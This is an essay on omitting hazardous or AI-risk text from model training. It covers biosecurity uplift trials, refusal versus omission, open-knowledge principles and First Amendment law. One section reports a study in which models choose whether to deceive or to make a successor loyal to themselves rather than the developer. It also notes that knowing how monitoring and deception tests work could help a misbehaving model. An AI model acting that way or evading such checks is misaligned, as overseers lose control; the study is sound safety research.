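More recent models help novices do much better on computer-based biology tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Ten participants, who had no science background, alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, worked either only with models or only without them. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

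This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model adds nothing to public sources. In one set of tasks, the team gave all the novices the published paper the problem was based on, which it suspects narrowed the gap between the groups. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so people better at using the models might have gained more.

Answering a problem well is still far from carrying out an attack. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) came closer by asking participants for whole attack plans in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The team, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, recruited 527 non-experts, most of whom had taken a relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. Each planned an attack as a fictional attacker,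 usually with a budget of $7,500. One group used a search engine on the first day and revised its plans with a model on the second. Another used only a search engine, and a third had the model from the start.

Specialists scored the plans without knowing which ones involved a model. The team called the uplift material only if the model improved some score by a statistically significant amount of at least a tenth of its scale, both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological plans showed the least uplift.

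The chemical results are the best evidence for the "already public" argument. Specialists rated the instruction in 69% of the chemical samples as at least as good as an expert's, yet there was no material uplift over a search engine. A model can evidently give excellent instructions that people could have managed without. However, the standard for material uplift was strict, so there may still have been some uplift, and the specialists were estimating the success of plans that nobody carried out.

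### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, tested whether novices could use harmless materials to perform tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their reagents from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

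Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models seemed to help somewhat on single tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and those with models finished about six days sooner. They also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

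So few people finished that the main result is weak evidence either way. A trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The team later pooled all the tasks and estimated that models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no effect and the doubling in the invented example.

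A later analysis by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that the models had caused some of the failures. In one task, participants had to choose DNA fragments from a set and join them. In the original coding, 56 people in the model group had asked for the right fragments, but only 12 made the correct product, which suggested that poor laboratory technique was the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked the laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that many participants had asked for several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could work, so the success rate at the hands-on step was 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original coding.

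The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so 41% is best read as an upper figure. But the reanalysis makes the trial less reassuring about newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and that the older ones performed much worse on badly written questions. A repeat of the trial today could well find more uplift.

### The tacit-knowledge objection

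Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down or teach, such as the feel of sterile technique. If making a weapon depends on it, neither a library nor a model can supply what a novice lacks, so leaving facts out of the model does not make harm less likely.

Jia, Bostock and Mak, who also work with SecureBio, reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn to pipette and keep samples sterile in days with supervision or weeks without it, that running a whole protocol takes weeks to months, and that diagnosing a failure nobody has documented takes years. They say the simplest path to misuse needs only the basic skills, and they point to the 7,500 students who enter the genetic engineering contest iGEM each year.

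Unlike most students in a contest, Active Site's participants had no teachers, and about 94% of them failed the core sequence despite eight weeks in a good laboratory. But more than half of those with only the internet managed cell culture, which experts had expected to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor. The need for tacit knowledge seems to be a real barrier at some steps but a low one at others, so anyone who relies on it in an argument should say which step they mean.

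An attacker also needs materials and money. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the reagents, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. Suppose that the 1% and 2% chances in the invented example apply only to attackers who already have everything they need, and that only one attacker in ten gets that far. Both chances then fall tenfold, and the omission avoids 60 deaths instead of 600. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* made a similar but smaller adjustment. They thought that if a future laboratory trial found fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double.

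People with some training in biology may also be a greater concern than novices. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from models because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on plans for a catastrophic biological scenario when they had a model, and 0.37 with the internet alone, although no plan was fully viable. In September 2026, CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* that the company had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support the development of biological weapons.

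A trained biologist can find the papers left out of a model's training data and paste them into the prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models answered almost as well as unfiltered ones when given the relevant text. Omission should work best against people who don't know what is missing, but in laboratory studies such people have so far gained little from models, which weakens the case for omission.

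### Evidence about refusal and about omission

None of these trials compared a model trained on the facts with the same model trained without them. They measured how much help a model adds, which is roughly the most that leaving out the facts could take away. The trials are better evidence about the effect of a model refusing to answer than about the effect of omitting facts from its training.

The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study used models with their safeguards in place, and 89.6% reported little difficulty in getting the information they wanted. The safeguards on those 2025 models have since changed, but at the time refusals did little to stop a persistent beginner. Active Site's participants used models without safety classifiers, so their results are closer to what someone could do with an open-weight model after removing its safeguards. If models in that state give little uplift,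 a developer adds little risk by relying on refusals that people can remove. If newer models give large uplift in that state, leaving out public facts could prevent more harm.

Amazon's experience supports the use of refusals in closed models. After finding uplift in the radiological plans, Amazon added training examples aimed at the problem and updated the filter around the model. In repeat tests, the model no longer crossed the thresholds. Anthropic says that when a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, a less capable model answers it instead. Neither method helps much once the weights are public.

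The Active Site trial also provides some accidental evidence about leaving out facts. Some models lacked the right answer and recommended the wrong DNA fragments, and many novices who relied on them never recovered. This suggests that a model without the right answer can hold people back, perhaps more than having no model would. But choosing the fragments required skill in analyzing sequences that the participants already had. Filtering out papers about dangerous viruses might not remove that skill, just as Kimi K3.1 Pro remained good at hacking after Moonshot cut security data from its later training.

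A direct test would add a third group to the laboratory trial and give it a filtered model. METR (2026) put the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million and said four people had worked on it for over a year. The companies concerned could afford that, but it would be harder to produce two leading models that differ only in their training data.

### When the feared agent is the model

Some developers have a different reason to omit text: the model itself might misbehave. The web has many stories, news reports and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. A model trained on this material might learn to predict that an AI assistant acts that way, and then do the same when it is the assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means pursuing aims that conflict with those of the people in charge.

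The "already public" objection is weak here because people's access to the stories elsewhere does not affect what this model learned from them, and training a rival's model on them does not make this one behave worse. The formula's last term can therefore be dropped, and the remaining question is whether removing the text changes the model's behavior.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch in *Alignment Pretraining* to test whether leaving out material makes harm less likely. Their word filter flagged 9.30% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining, including much ordinary discussion of AI. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. In one, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developer's stated goals or to the model's own.

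| Training text | Bad choices, questions from articles | Bad choices, questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more. The team wrote the added stories to match the questions drawn from articles, so the 9% partly reflects training tailored to the test. But it wrote none for the textbook questions, and bad choices still fell to 6% on those. Combining the filter with the good examples did about as well as the examples alone. Most of the benefit remained when the team added the examples only in the last tenth of training. The average score across seven tests of general ability fell by at most 4 percentage points.

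The models were small and chose between two written options, and a model that picks the right answer may still act badly when it has real tools. Ordinary post-training also narrowed the difference but did not eliminate it. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples.

The main objection to filtering such text is that the model will understand the subject less well. People ask models about AI risk, and researchers use them to look for deception in other models, which is harder for a model that has read little about deception. The scenarios measured which action the models chose, so they can't show how much understanding the filter removed. After post-training, the model that had read extra stories of bad behavior made fewer bad choices than the unfiltered model, which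 suggests that exposure has some value. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behavior easier for later training to target. This fits the earlier finding that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke.

Good examples shape a model's tendencies better than omission does, and they remove nothing that users might want to know. The case for omission is stronger for practical details that a misbehaving model could exploit, such as how a company's monitoring works or which tests it uses to catch deception. Good examples would not make those details less useful to such a model. But a model with web access could still look them up, so the developer would also have to block access to them while the model is in use.

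## Claims for open knowledge and a right to learn

Withholding public knowledge from an AI model can wrong the people who lose something by it, even if it makes an attack less likely. Scientists, librarians and governments wrote down principles of open knowledge before chatbots became a common way to look things up. Whether those principles count against withholding depends largely on who is making the claim. The claim could come from an author who wants to be read, a reader who wants to know something, a developer who wants to train on everything, or perhaps the model.

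### Findings as common property

The sociologist Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, described four norms that scientists feel bound by, including "communism", in the sense of common ownership. Under this norm, findings belong to the scientific community because every finding builds on earlier work, and the discoverer keeps only a claim to recognition. Keeping a result secret breaks the norm even if the scientist has no selfish motive. Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, whom the novelist Aldous Huxley thought selfish and antisocial for leaving important discoveries unpublished.

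Merton also quotes the French naturalist Réaumur, whom some people criticized for publishing trade secrets about steelmaking. Réaumur asked whether discoveries are so much our own that the public has no right to them. He thought he owed a duty to his own country first, but also to the rest of the world.

Merton inferred the norms from what scientists write, what they do and what makes them indignant. He was describing a moral consensus, but he also argued that it serves science's aim of extending reliable knowledge, because colleagues can only check results they can see. He thought this scrutiny explained the rarity of fraud better than any special honesty among scientists. Merton does not consider in the essay whether a finding could be too dangerous to share. He wrote it three years before the bombing of Hiroshima, and he remarked in a later note that the bombing made many more scientists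 aware of the social consequences of their work.

Leaving a published paper out of a model does not break this norm as Merton stated it. The author has already communicated the finding, and colleagues can still read, test and cite it. The norm would apply more directly if scientists came to rely mainly on models to find and combine each other's results, because omitting a paper would then interrupt communication between scientists.

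The open-access movement wanted people to process the scientific literature with software as well as read it. In February 2002, sixteen scholars, publishers and librarians signed the declaration on the Budapest Open Access Initiative's *Read the Declaration* page. Under their definition, anyone may copy open-access articles, "pass them as data to software" or use them for any other lawful purpose. Authors keep only the right to control the integrity of their work and to be properly credited.

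An author who publishes on those terms has in effect agreed to AI training in advance, but the permission doesn't oblige anyone to use the work. A developer that leaves an open-access virology paper out of its training data is in much the same position as a teacher who leaves it off a reading list. The permission also makes omission easier to undo, since anyone can download the missing papers in bulk.

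Authors therefore have a fairly weak claim against omission. They have no right to be in every library, and it is hard to see why they would have a right to be in every model. On Merton's account, scientists can demand recognition, but chatbots often repeat a finding without naming its author, so an author loses little credit by being left out.

The most recent of these principles, UNESCO's (2021) Recommendation on Open Science, says that access should be "as open as possible" and that any restriction must be proportionate and justified on one of a fixed set of grounds. These grounds include national security, public order, and the protection of endangered species. Endangered species are presumably included because a map of their nesting sites would help poachers. UNESCO thus accepts that access to accurate data can do harm.

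Omission probably does not restrict access in UNESCO's sense, because the paper itself stays open. If it does, the cruder filter in *Deep Ignorance* would probably be disproportionate, since most of the documents it removed seem to have been harmless. UNESCO also recommends letting specific users see data that cannot be fully open, which is close to EleutherAI's idea of a separate database for trusted users. UNESCO expects the need for restrictions to change over time, and omission adapts badly to such changes because restoring a subject takes more training.

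### The freedom to read

In the American Library Association's *Freedom to Read Statement* (1953), librarians and publishers declared that people should be able to read even what the majority considers dangerous. The current wording, last amended in 2004, also rejects suppression in the name of safety or national security. The American Library Association (2023) and the publishers reaffirmed the statement on its seventieth anniversary.

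The librarians' main premise is that ordinary people, using their critical judgment, "will select the good and reject the bad". This works for propaganda, because a reader who sees through it is safe from it. It works much less well for a method of growing a dangerous virus. The librarians would answer a bad book with a good one, but a good book can't refute a method that works. Someone who follows the method may have understood it perfectly, and the people at risk are others who never read it.

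Other parts of the statement apply better to AI. The librarians and publishers suspected that pressure from officials and campaigners leads people to suppress more on their own initiative than censors demand. A company worried about bad publicity could easily make the same mistake when setting a filter's threshold. They also wrote that the freedom to read means little to people who can't get material suited to their purpose, so readers need "positive provision" as well as an absence of restraint. By that standard, access to virology journals does little for a patient who needs someone to explain them.

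No library can hold everything, so librarians must distinguish selection from censorship. IFLA (1999), the international federation of library associations, asks libraries to offer the widest variety of materials and to choose them on professional grounds, not political, moral or religious ones. A small-town library can leave out specialist virology because nobody there would borrow it. An AI developer might leave out the same subject because someone could misuse it, and it is unclear from IFLA's wording whether that reason is professional or moral.

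A library user can also see from the catalogue that a book is missing and order it from elsewhere. Users of AI models have no comparable catalogue. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, examined eight leading AI companies and found that none disclosed its training datasets. A user can't tell whether a vague answer about a virus comes from a filter, a gap in the published research or an ordinary mistake.

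Librarians have begun to address this problem. American Libraries' *Council II* (2026) reported in June that the American Library Association's council had approved guidance on AI. The association's *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* advises libraries to check AI search tools regularly for patterns that limit access to particular topics, and to keep search methods that don't use AI. These measures would help readers notice when a model is missing a fact and look for it elsewhere, though they wouldn't restore the fact to the model.

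Calling an omission "censorship" does little to show whether it is justified. *Censorship, Artificial Intelligence, and AI Literacy* applies the term to the use of AI systems to selectively suppress information that the people in control consider undesirable. That definition covers both a spam filter and a classifier that removes virology papers from training data.

### Two human-rights covenants

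Two UN treaties of 1966 legally bind the states that have ratified them. Article 19 of one of them, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to seek and receive information of all kinds. The earlier Universal Declaration of Human Rights has similar wording, which IFLA (2019) quotes in support of a "right to know". The *Joint Statement on Freedom of Expression* (2002), issued by the librarians' and publishers' associations IFLA and IPA, insists that Article 19 must apply online too.

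Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights gives everyone the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. In *General comment No. 25* (2020), the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the covenant, counts both scientific knowledge and products such as vaccines among those benefits. An introduction from the Global Campus of Human Rights emphasizes that the right also covers taking part in science. A patient group that uses a chatbot to work through research on its own disease could plausibly claim to be taking part.

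*The Glasgow Declaration on Libraries, Information Services and Intellectual Freedom*, issued by the library federation IFLA, proclaims a right of access to information "without restriction". Governments have never agreed to such an absolute right, and both international human rights covenants allow limits.

| Text | Accepted reasons for a limit | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Civil and political rights, Article 19 | The rights or reputations of others; national security; public order, health or morals | A law must provide for the limit, and the limit must be necessary |
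| Economic, social and cultural rights, Articles 15 and 4 | The general welfare in a democratic society | A law must set the limit, which must be compatible with the nature of the right |

The committees that monitor the covenants read these conditions strictly. A government that restricts expression under Article 19 must show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat. Under Article 15, a government must choose the least restrictive workable measure.

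Suppose a government ordered every AI developer to leave detailed virology out of its models. Preventing a biological attack would be an acceptable aim under both covenants, but the government would find it harder to show that the order was necessary. Laboratory trials have not yet established how much models help novices, and the developer of a closed model can block dangerous answers without removing the knowledge behind them. Blocking answers is no longer an option once anyone can download the weights, so leaving the knowledge out may be the mildest measure that still has some effect. An order that covered only open-weight models and a narrow set of papers would be much easier to defend than a general one.

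A company that omits the same papers by choice breaks neither covenant, since the covenants bind states. Most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters in the United States or China, and neither country has ratified both covenants. The United States has ratified only the one on civil and political rights, and China only the one on economic, social and cultural rights.

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues nevertheless judge companies by the same standards of legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality. They sent 512 lawful but controversial prompts to eight models and found that refusals had become less common since 2024. The prompts covered topics such as political discourse and elections, so the results show how willing the models are to argue a contested position, not whether they lack particular scientific facts.

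### Is an open library enough?

A developer can reply that omission takes nothing away from readers, because every omitted paper is still in the library or online. How good this reply is depends on how many people would go and look. The loss can be written as

questions left unanswered = Q × (1 − r)

where Q is the number of legitimate questions that the model can't answer because of the omission, and r is the share of people asking them who find the answer elsewhere. Take an invented figure of a million such questions a year. If r is 0.95, 50,000 go unanswered, and if r is 0.5, 500,000 do. The "open library" reply amounts to saying that r is close to 1.

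The available figures measure how many people use AI, which is only indirect evidence about r. The lawyer Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, cites a July 2025 poll in which 60% of Americans, and 74% of those under 30, used AI to find information. OpenAI (2025) told the US government in March 2025 that more than 400 million people were using ChatGPT, and Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues cite an August 2025 news report that it was about to reach 700 million weekly users. These figures don't measure how many people look no further than AI for an answer, and someone who asks a chatbot for recipes may still take a medical question to a doctor.

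The share probably varies widely from reader to reader. A virologist has journal subscriptions and colleagues to ask, while a member of the public may run into a paywall, which UNESCO considers incompatible with its recommendation. A developer could raise r with little effort by telling users which subjects it has left out, so they know to look further. The American Library Association objects to labels that mark a work as dangerous, but such a notice would only describe a gap in the model.

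Libraries can also help readers supply text that a model is missing. IFLA (2025) asks publishers and vendors not to write contracts that unduly restrict library users' use of AI. If the contract permits it, a student could paste the missing article from a library database into a chatbot.

The formula leaves out wrong answers, which may be worse than missing ones. Merton worried that laypeople have trouble telling real science from myth, and that a myth often sounds more plausible because it is closer to common sense. A filter based on a list of technical terms could make this problem worse, because a careful paper about a virus is full of such terms, while a rumor about it may contain none. The filter is therefore more likely to remove the paper than the rumor. O'Brien and colleagues did not test for this effect, but it would be worth testing.

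### OpenAI's freedom to learn

OpenAI argued for a "freedom to learn" in the proposals it submitted for a national AI plan in March 2025. It used the phrase, which appears in the heading of the copyright section, to link Americans' freedom to learn from AI with the ability of American models to learn from copyrighted works.

OpenAI argued that training qualifies as fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent, because models extract patterns from works and are trained not to reproduce them for the public. It criticized European rules that let copyright owners opt out, saying they make the supply of training data unpredictable. It also predicted that Chinese developers would have unrestricted access to data, and said "the race for AI is effectively over" if American companies lost fair use.

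Most of this has no bearing on hazardous facts. Fair use permits a company to copy a book but doesn't require it to. Whether training hurts sales of a chemistry textbook is irrelevant to someone who fears that the model will help build a chemical weapon.

The argument from competition is more relevant, because a company that leaves a subject out of its model may lose customers to a rival that includes it. But Chinese developers have also left out some data. Moonshot, for example, removed security data from the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

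OpenAI didn't treat the freedom to learn as unlimited either. In the same submission, it complained that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek more readily explained how to commit identity fraud. It also asked the government for classified intelligence to help American companies reduce risks from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its filtering of the gpt-oss models also suggests that it accepts limits on what models should learn.

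There is no contradiction here if the freedom to learn means freedom from interference by outsiders such as copyright owners and regulators. A company can believe that nobody should force it to leave out a book and still decide to leave one out. OpenAI's argument might support a developer's objection to a government order, but it gives users no grounds to complain about a filter the developer chose.

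One of OpenAI's premises does support those users' case. OpenAI wrote that drawing data from the widest possible range of sources leads to innovations that "deliver even more knowledge". If that is right, every omission causes some loss, which may be small for most people and much larger for those who work on the omitted subject.

### Editors, models and readers

Barthold, who works at the think tank TechFreedom, argues that Americans have a constitutional right to receive information from any source, even one that isn't human, such as a chatbot. He also says developers have a separate right, because choosing training data is an editorial decision like a newspaper editor's.

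The two rights support each other when a government restricts a model, but not when the company itself withholds knowledge. Barthold notes that companies don't want their models to give hacking instructions or help build illegal weapons, and he counts removing such material as an editorial choice. He also denies that the state can require a fair mix of opinions in training data. A reader who accepts his whole argument can object to a government's filter but has no legal claim against a company's.

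Neither OpenAI nor Barthold argues that a model itself has a right to knowledge. OpenAI writes of a model's "ability to learn", but it invokes the freedom of Americans who would learn from AI. Barthold bases his case on human readers and editors, so he doesn't need to show that a model has interests.

The American Library Association offers readers more than Barthold does, since it asks others to provide information as well as not interfere with access to it. But it places the duty to provide on librarians and publishers, who accepted it as part of their profession, and AI developers have made no similar promise. The association's 2026 guidance describes them as a small number of companies whose incentives don't match those of libraries or the public good. Readers with a good library and several models to choose from can't reasonably expect any one company to supply every fact. They would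 have a better claim if a few companies replaced libraries as the place where most people look things up and all left out the same things.

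## When a government orders facts left out

Suppose Congress banned training AI models on text that teaches how to make nerve agents, lethal chemicals such as sarin and VX. Parts of their chemistry appear in published papers. An AI company could sue under the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to make laws "abridging the freedom of speech". A judge would first have to decide whether the ban restricts anything the amendment protects. If it does, the result would depend on how strict a test the judge applies and whether the text falls within an exception for dangerous speech.

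### Choosing the training text

The developer would probably first argue that choosing training text is speech. The best precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a challenge to Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. A majority of the Supreme Court said that compiling other people's posts into a feed is expressive activity. Barthold's view that developers act as editors when they choose training data is based on this ruling.

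Barthold concedes that the Court didn't need this part of its opinion to decide the case. Four justices also wondered whether the reasoning extends to AI. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, quotes Justice Barrett, who asked whether a human has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners simply tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts. Justice Alito, joined by two colleagues, raised a similar doubt. These doubts seem weaker for training data, because people decide what a filter should look for even when software does the searching.

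In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) compare a developer's choice of sources to the way a publisher runs a newspaper. They admit that the comparison "may prove too much", since hiring and firing also affect what a company publishes, and the First Amendment presumably doesn't protect every such decision. A developer that keeps a chemistry archive because it improves test scores isn't obviously expressing a view about chemistry.

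An August 2026 ruling from a federal court in San Jose could further weaken the developer's argument. According to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), the court held that the First Amendment protects blocking speech but not recommending it. The case did not concern training data, but if other courts applied this distinction to it, a company would have a stronger right to leave text out than to include it, and the nerve-agent law restricts only including text.

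### Are the weights speech?

The developer could also argue that the law restricts the model itself. The closest precedents concern encryption software, which the government once regulated as a weapon, requiring a license to export it. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written for an academic project. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the First Amendment protected his source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, but it never did so because the government relaxed its rules.

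In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is a way for programmers to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes from these cases that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss, but not weights. Because nobody debates a model's parameters one by one, Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the form of a program that only a machine uses, and say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect it. But the panel expressed no opinion on object code, so the precedent is weaker than they suggest.

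People can't read the numbers in a model's weights, but they can't read the numbers in an e-book file either, so unreadability doesn't settle whether weights are speech. However, an e-book file reproduces one text that an author chose, while a model's weights can produce countless texts that nobody chose. The argument about weights therefore depends largely on whether the model's outputs are speech.

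### Whose speech is an answer?

Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that when a chatbot answers a question, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. The developer built the system to say almost anything and can't predict what it will say. Salib compares the developer to a parent, who isn't speaking when the child speaks. The answer isn't the user's speech either, because the user asked in order to get something new. The company also can't claim the answer as corporate speech, because a corporation's speech rights derive from those of the people in it.

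Barthold thinks this demands too much human control. Jackson Pollock didn't know exactly where his paint would land, and no librarian knows every opinion on the shelves, yet the First Amendment protects paintings and libraries. Barthold also relies on *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court protected the organizers of a St. Patrick's Day parade who had let in many different groups without editing their messages. In Barthold's view, some human choice at any stage is enough, as long as the end product is expressive.

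*The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) takes a middle position, extending protection to AI-generated content "insofar as it bears on democratic self-government". An answer about the treaty banning chemical weapons would easily pass that test, but a list of reaction steps probably wouldn't. At a September 2026 panel on Capitol Hill, recorded by NetCaucus (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that some of what developers do to create chatbots is expressive. She rejected treating either everything or nothing as speech.

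The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies. She sued after her teenage son took his own life following conversations with one of the company's chatbots, and the company asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", Courthouse News reported. She limited this to that stage of the case and let the company assert its users' right to receive the output, according to a report on Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment website. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her order.

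### The reader's right

Volokh and his co-authors think the strongest argument rests on the interests of readers, whether or not there is a speaker. They point out that Aristotle, being dead, has no constitutional rights, but living people still have a First Amendment interest in reading him. They say the same of a chatbot's answers, which can be valuable to a reader whoever or whatever composed them.

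The right to receive information has a substantial history. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court relied on the American addressee's rights, not the foreign sender's. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), it overturned a man's conviction for keeping obscene films at home and said the Constitution protects a right to receive information and ideas. Barthold admits that *Stanley* is partly about privacy in the home, and the Court later refused to extend it to child sexual abuse material.

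The right to receive ideas is weaker when people ask the government to provide something. In *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), students sued a New York school board for removing books from school libraries. Four of the nine justices said the right limited the board's power, but no majority adopted that reasoning. In May 2025 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that readers in Llano County, Texas, could not use the right to challenge the public library's removal of 17 books. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December.

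The Llano County ruling would help the government only if it were choosing text for its own models. But the nerve-agent law restricts what private companies may offer, as the postal law in *Lamont* restricted what Americans could get from abroad.

Salib reads the history differently. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused a visa. The Court recognized their interest in listening but upheld the refusal because the government had given a legitimate reason. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), it upheld a ban on face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners. Salib argues that judges required much less justification from the government in both cases because only the listeners had speech rights. Since a chatbot has no speech rights either, he concludes that a sincere and legitimate safety reason should be enough. He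 considers *Lamont* different because it was about making people reveal their political interests.

*Lamont* still looks like the better precedent for this law. Courts give the government unusual latitude over borders and prisons, but a company training a model in California involves neither. In *Kleindienst*, the government argued that the professors could read the Belgian's books instead, but the Court was reluctant to say that other sources eliminated their interest in hearing him. The argument that readers can still go to the library would therefore help the government's case but would not be enough to win it.

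### Which test applies?

If the First Amendment applies, a judge must decide how strictly to review the law. The law appears to be content-based, meaning it singles out speech for what it conveys, because someone has to read a document to find out whether it teaches nerve-agent synthesis. Content-based laws must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

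The government would prefer a judge to see the law as regulating conduct. Training is an industrial process, and Mark and Scher describe several cases in which judges upheld restrictions on software because the restrictions targeted what the software did. Such a law faces intermediate scrutiny, so it must serve an important interest and fit that interest reasonably well, but it need not be the least restrictive option.

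Salib also points to *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Supreme Court upheld limits on where adult cinemas could open because the city aimed to prevent crime in the neighborhood, not to suppress the films' ideas. But in *Boos v. Barry* (1988) the Court said that listeners' reactions to speech don't count as side effects like neighborhood crime. A nerve-agent attack would happen because somebody used what the text taught, so *Renton* is a poor match.

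*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is more useful to the government. A group wanted to teach peaceful dispute resolution to organizations that the United States had designated as terrorist. The government said the ban on supporting such organizations regulated conduct, but the Supreme Court found that in this case the ban applied because of what the group wanted to say. The Court applied a demanding test but upheld the ban without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning could cover AI-assisted biological weapons. But *Holder* concerned help given directly to named organizations, while the training law would affect what everyone can learn from a model.

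Enforcing the law could create another problem if it involves a prior restraint, a government order that stops expression before it takes place. Such orders are nearly always unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government had to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", and it failed. In one of the few exceptions, a 1979 injunction stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

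Fining a developer after training isn't a prior restraint in this sense, but requiring an agency to approve every dataset might be. Mark and Scher say a licensing system needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, with the burden on the government to justify a refusal. The developer could also argue that approving training data controls speech at an earlier stage than licensing films or parades did.

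### Nerve agents under strict scrutiny

Preventing chemical attacks is almost certainly a compelling interest. The government would have more trouble showing that the training law restricts no more than necessary and does enough good to justify the restriction.

"Text that teaches nerve-agent synthesis" is a vague category. Some insecticides are chemically related to nerve agents, so the phrase could cover a pesticide patent, a toxicology textbook or a paper on detecting the poison in blood. A cautious developer would remove all of them. The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Smith v. California* (1959), after a city held a bookseller responsible for an obscene book in his shop. The Court reasoned that a seller liable for every book would stock fewer lawful ones, which would limit what the public could read. The *Deep Ignorance* filters provide some technical evidence that developers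 could remove too much, since most of the documents removed by the crudest filter seem to have been harmless.

The law also leaves the same text in print. A judge might ask why the government restricts a paper in a training set but not in a library. The Supreme Court has said that narrow tailoring need not be perfect, so the government could answer that a model explains the paper and helps the reader fix mistakes, but it would need evidence. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's limits on selling violent video games to children partly because the state hadn't shown that the games caused harm. The trial by Gupta and colleagues would weaken the government's case because it found no material uplift from models over a search engine for chemical plans. A judge who followed *Holder* would give more weight to officials' predictions about national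 security, and the choice between *Brown* and *Holder* could decide the case.

Salib thinks a law aimed only at the worst outputs, such as instructions for making VX, might survive strict scrutiny. He doubts such a law would be enough, because users often find prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Regulators would want a safety margin that also covered instructions for tear gas or rat poison, and a law that broad could fail strict scrutiny. He also says nobody knows how to write rules on training data that guarantee a safe model. If he is right, the nerve-agent law restricts too much text without ensuring that models are safe.

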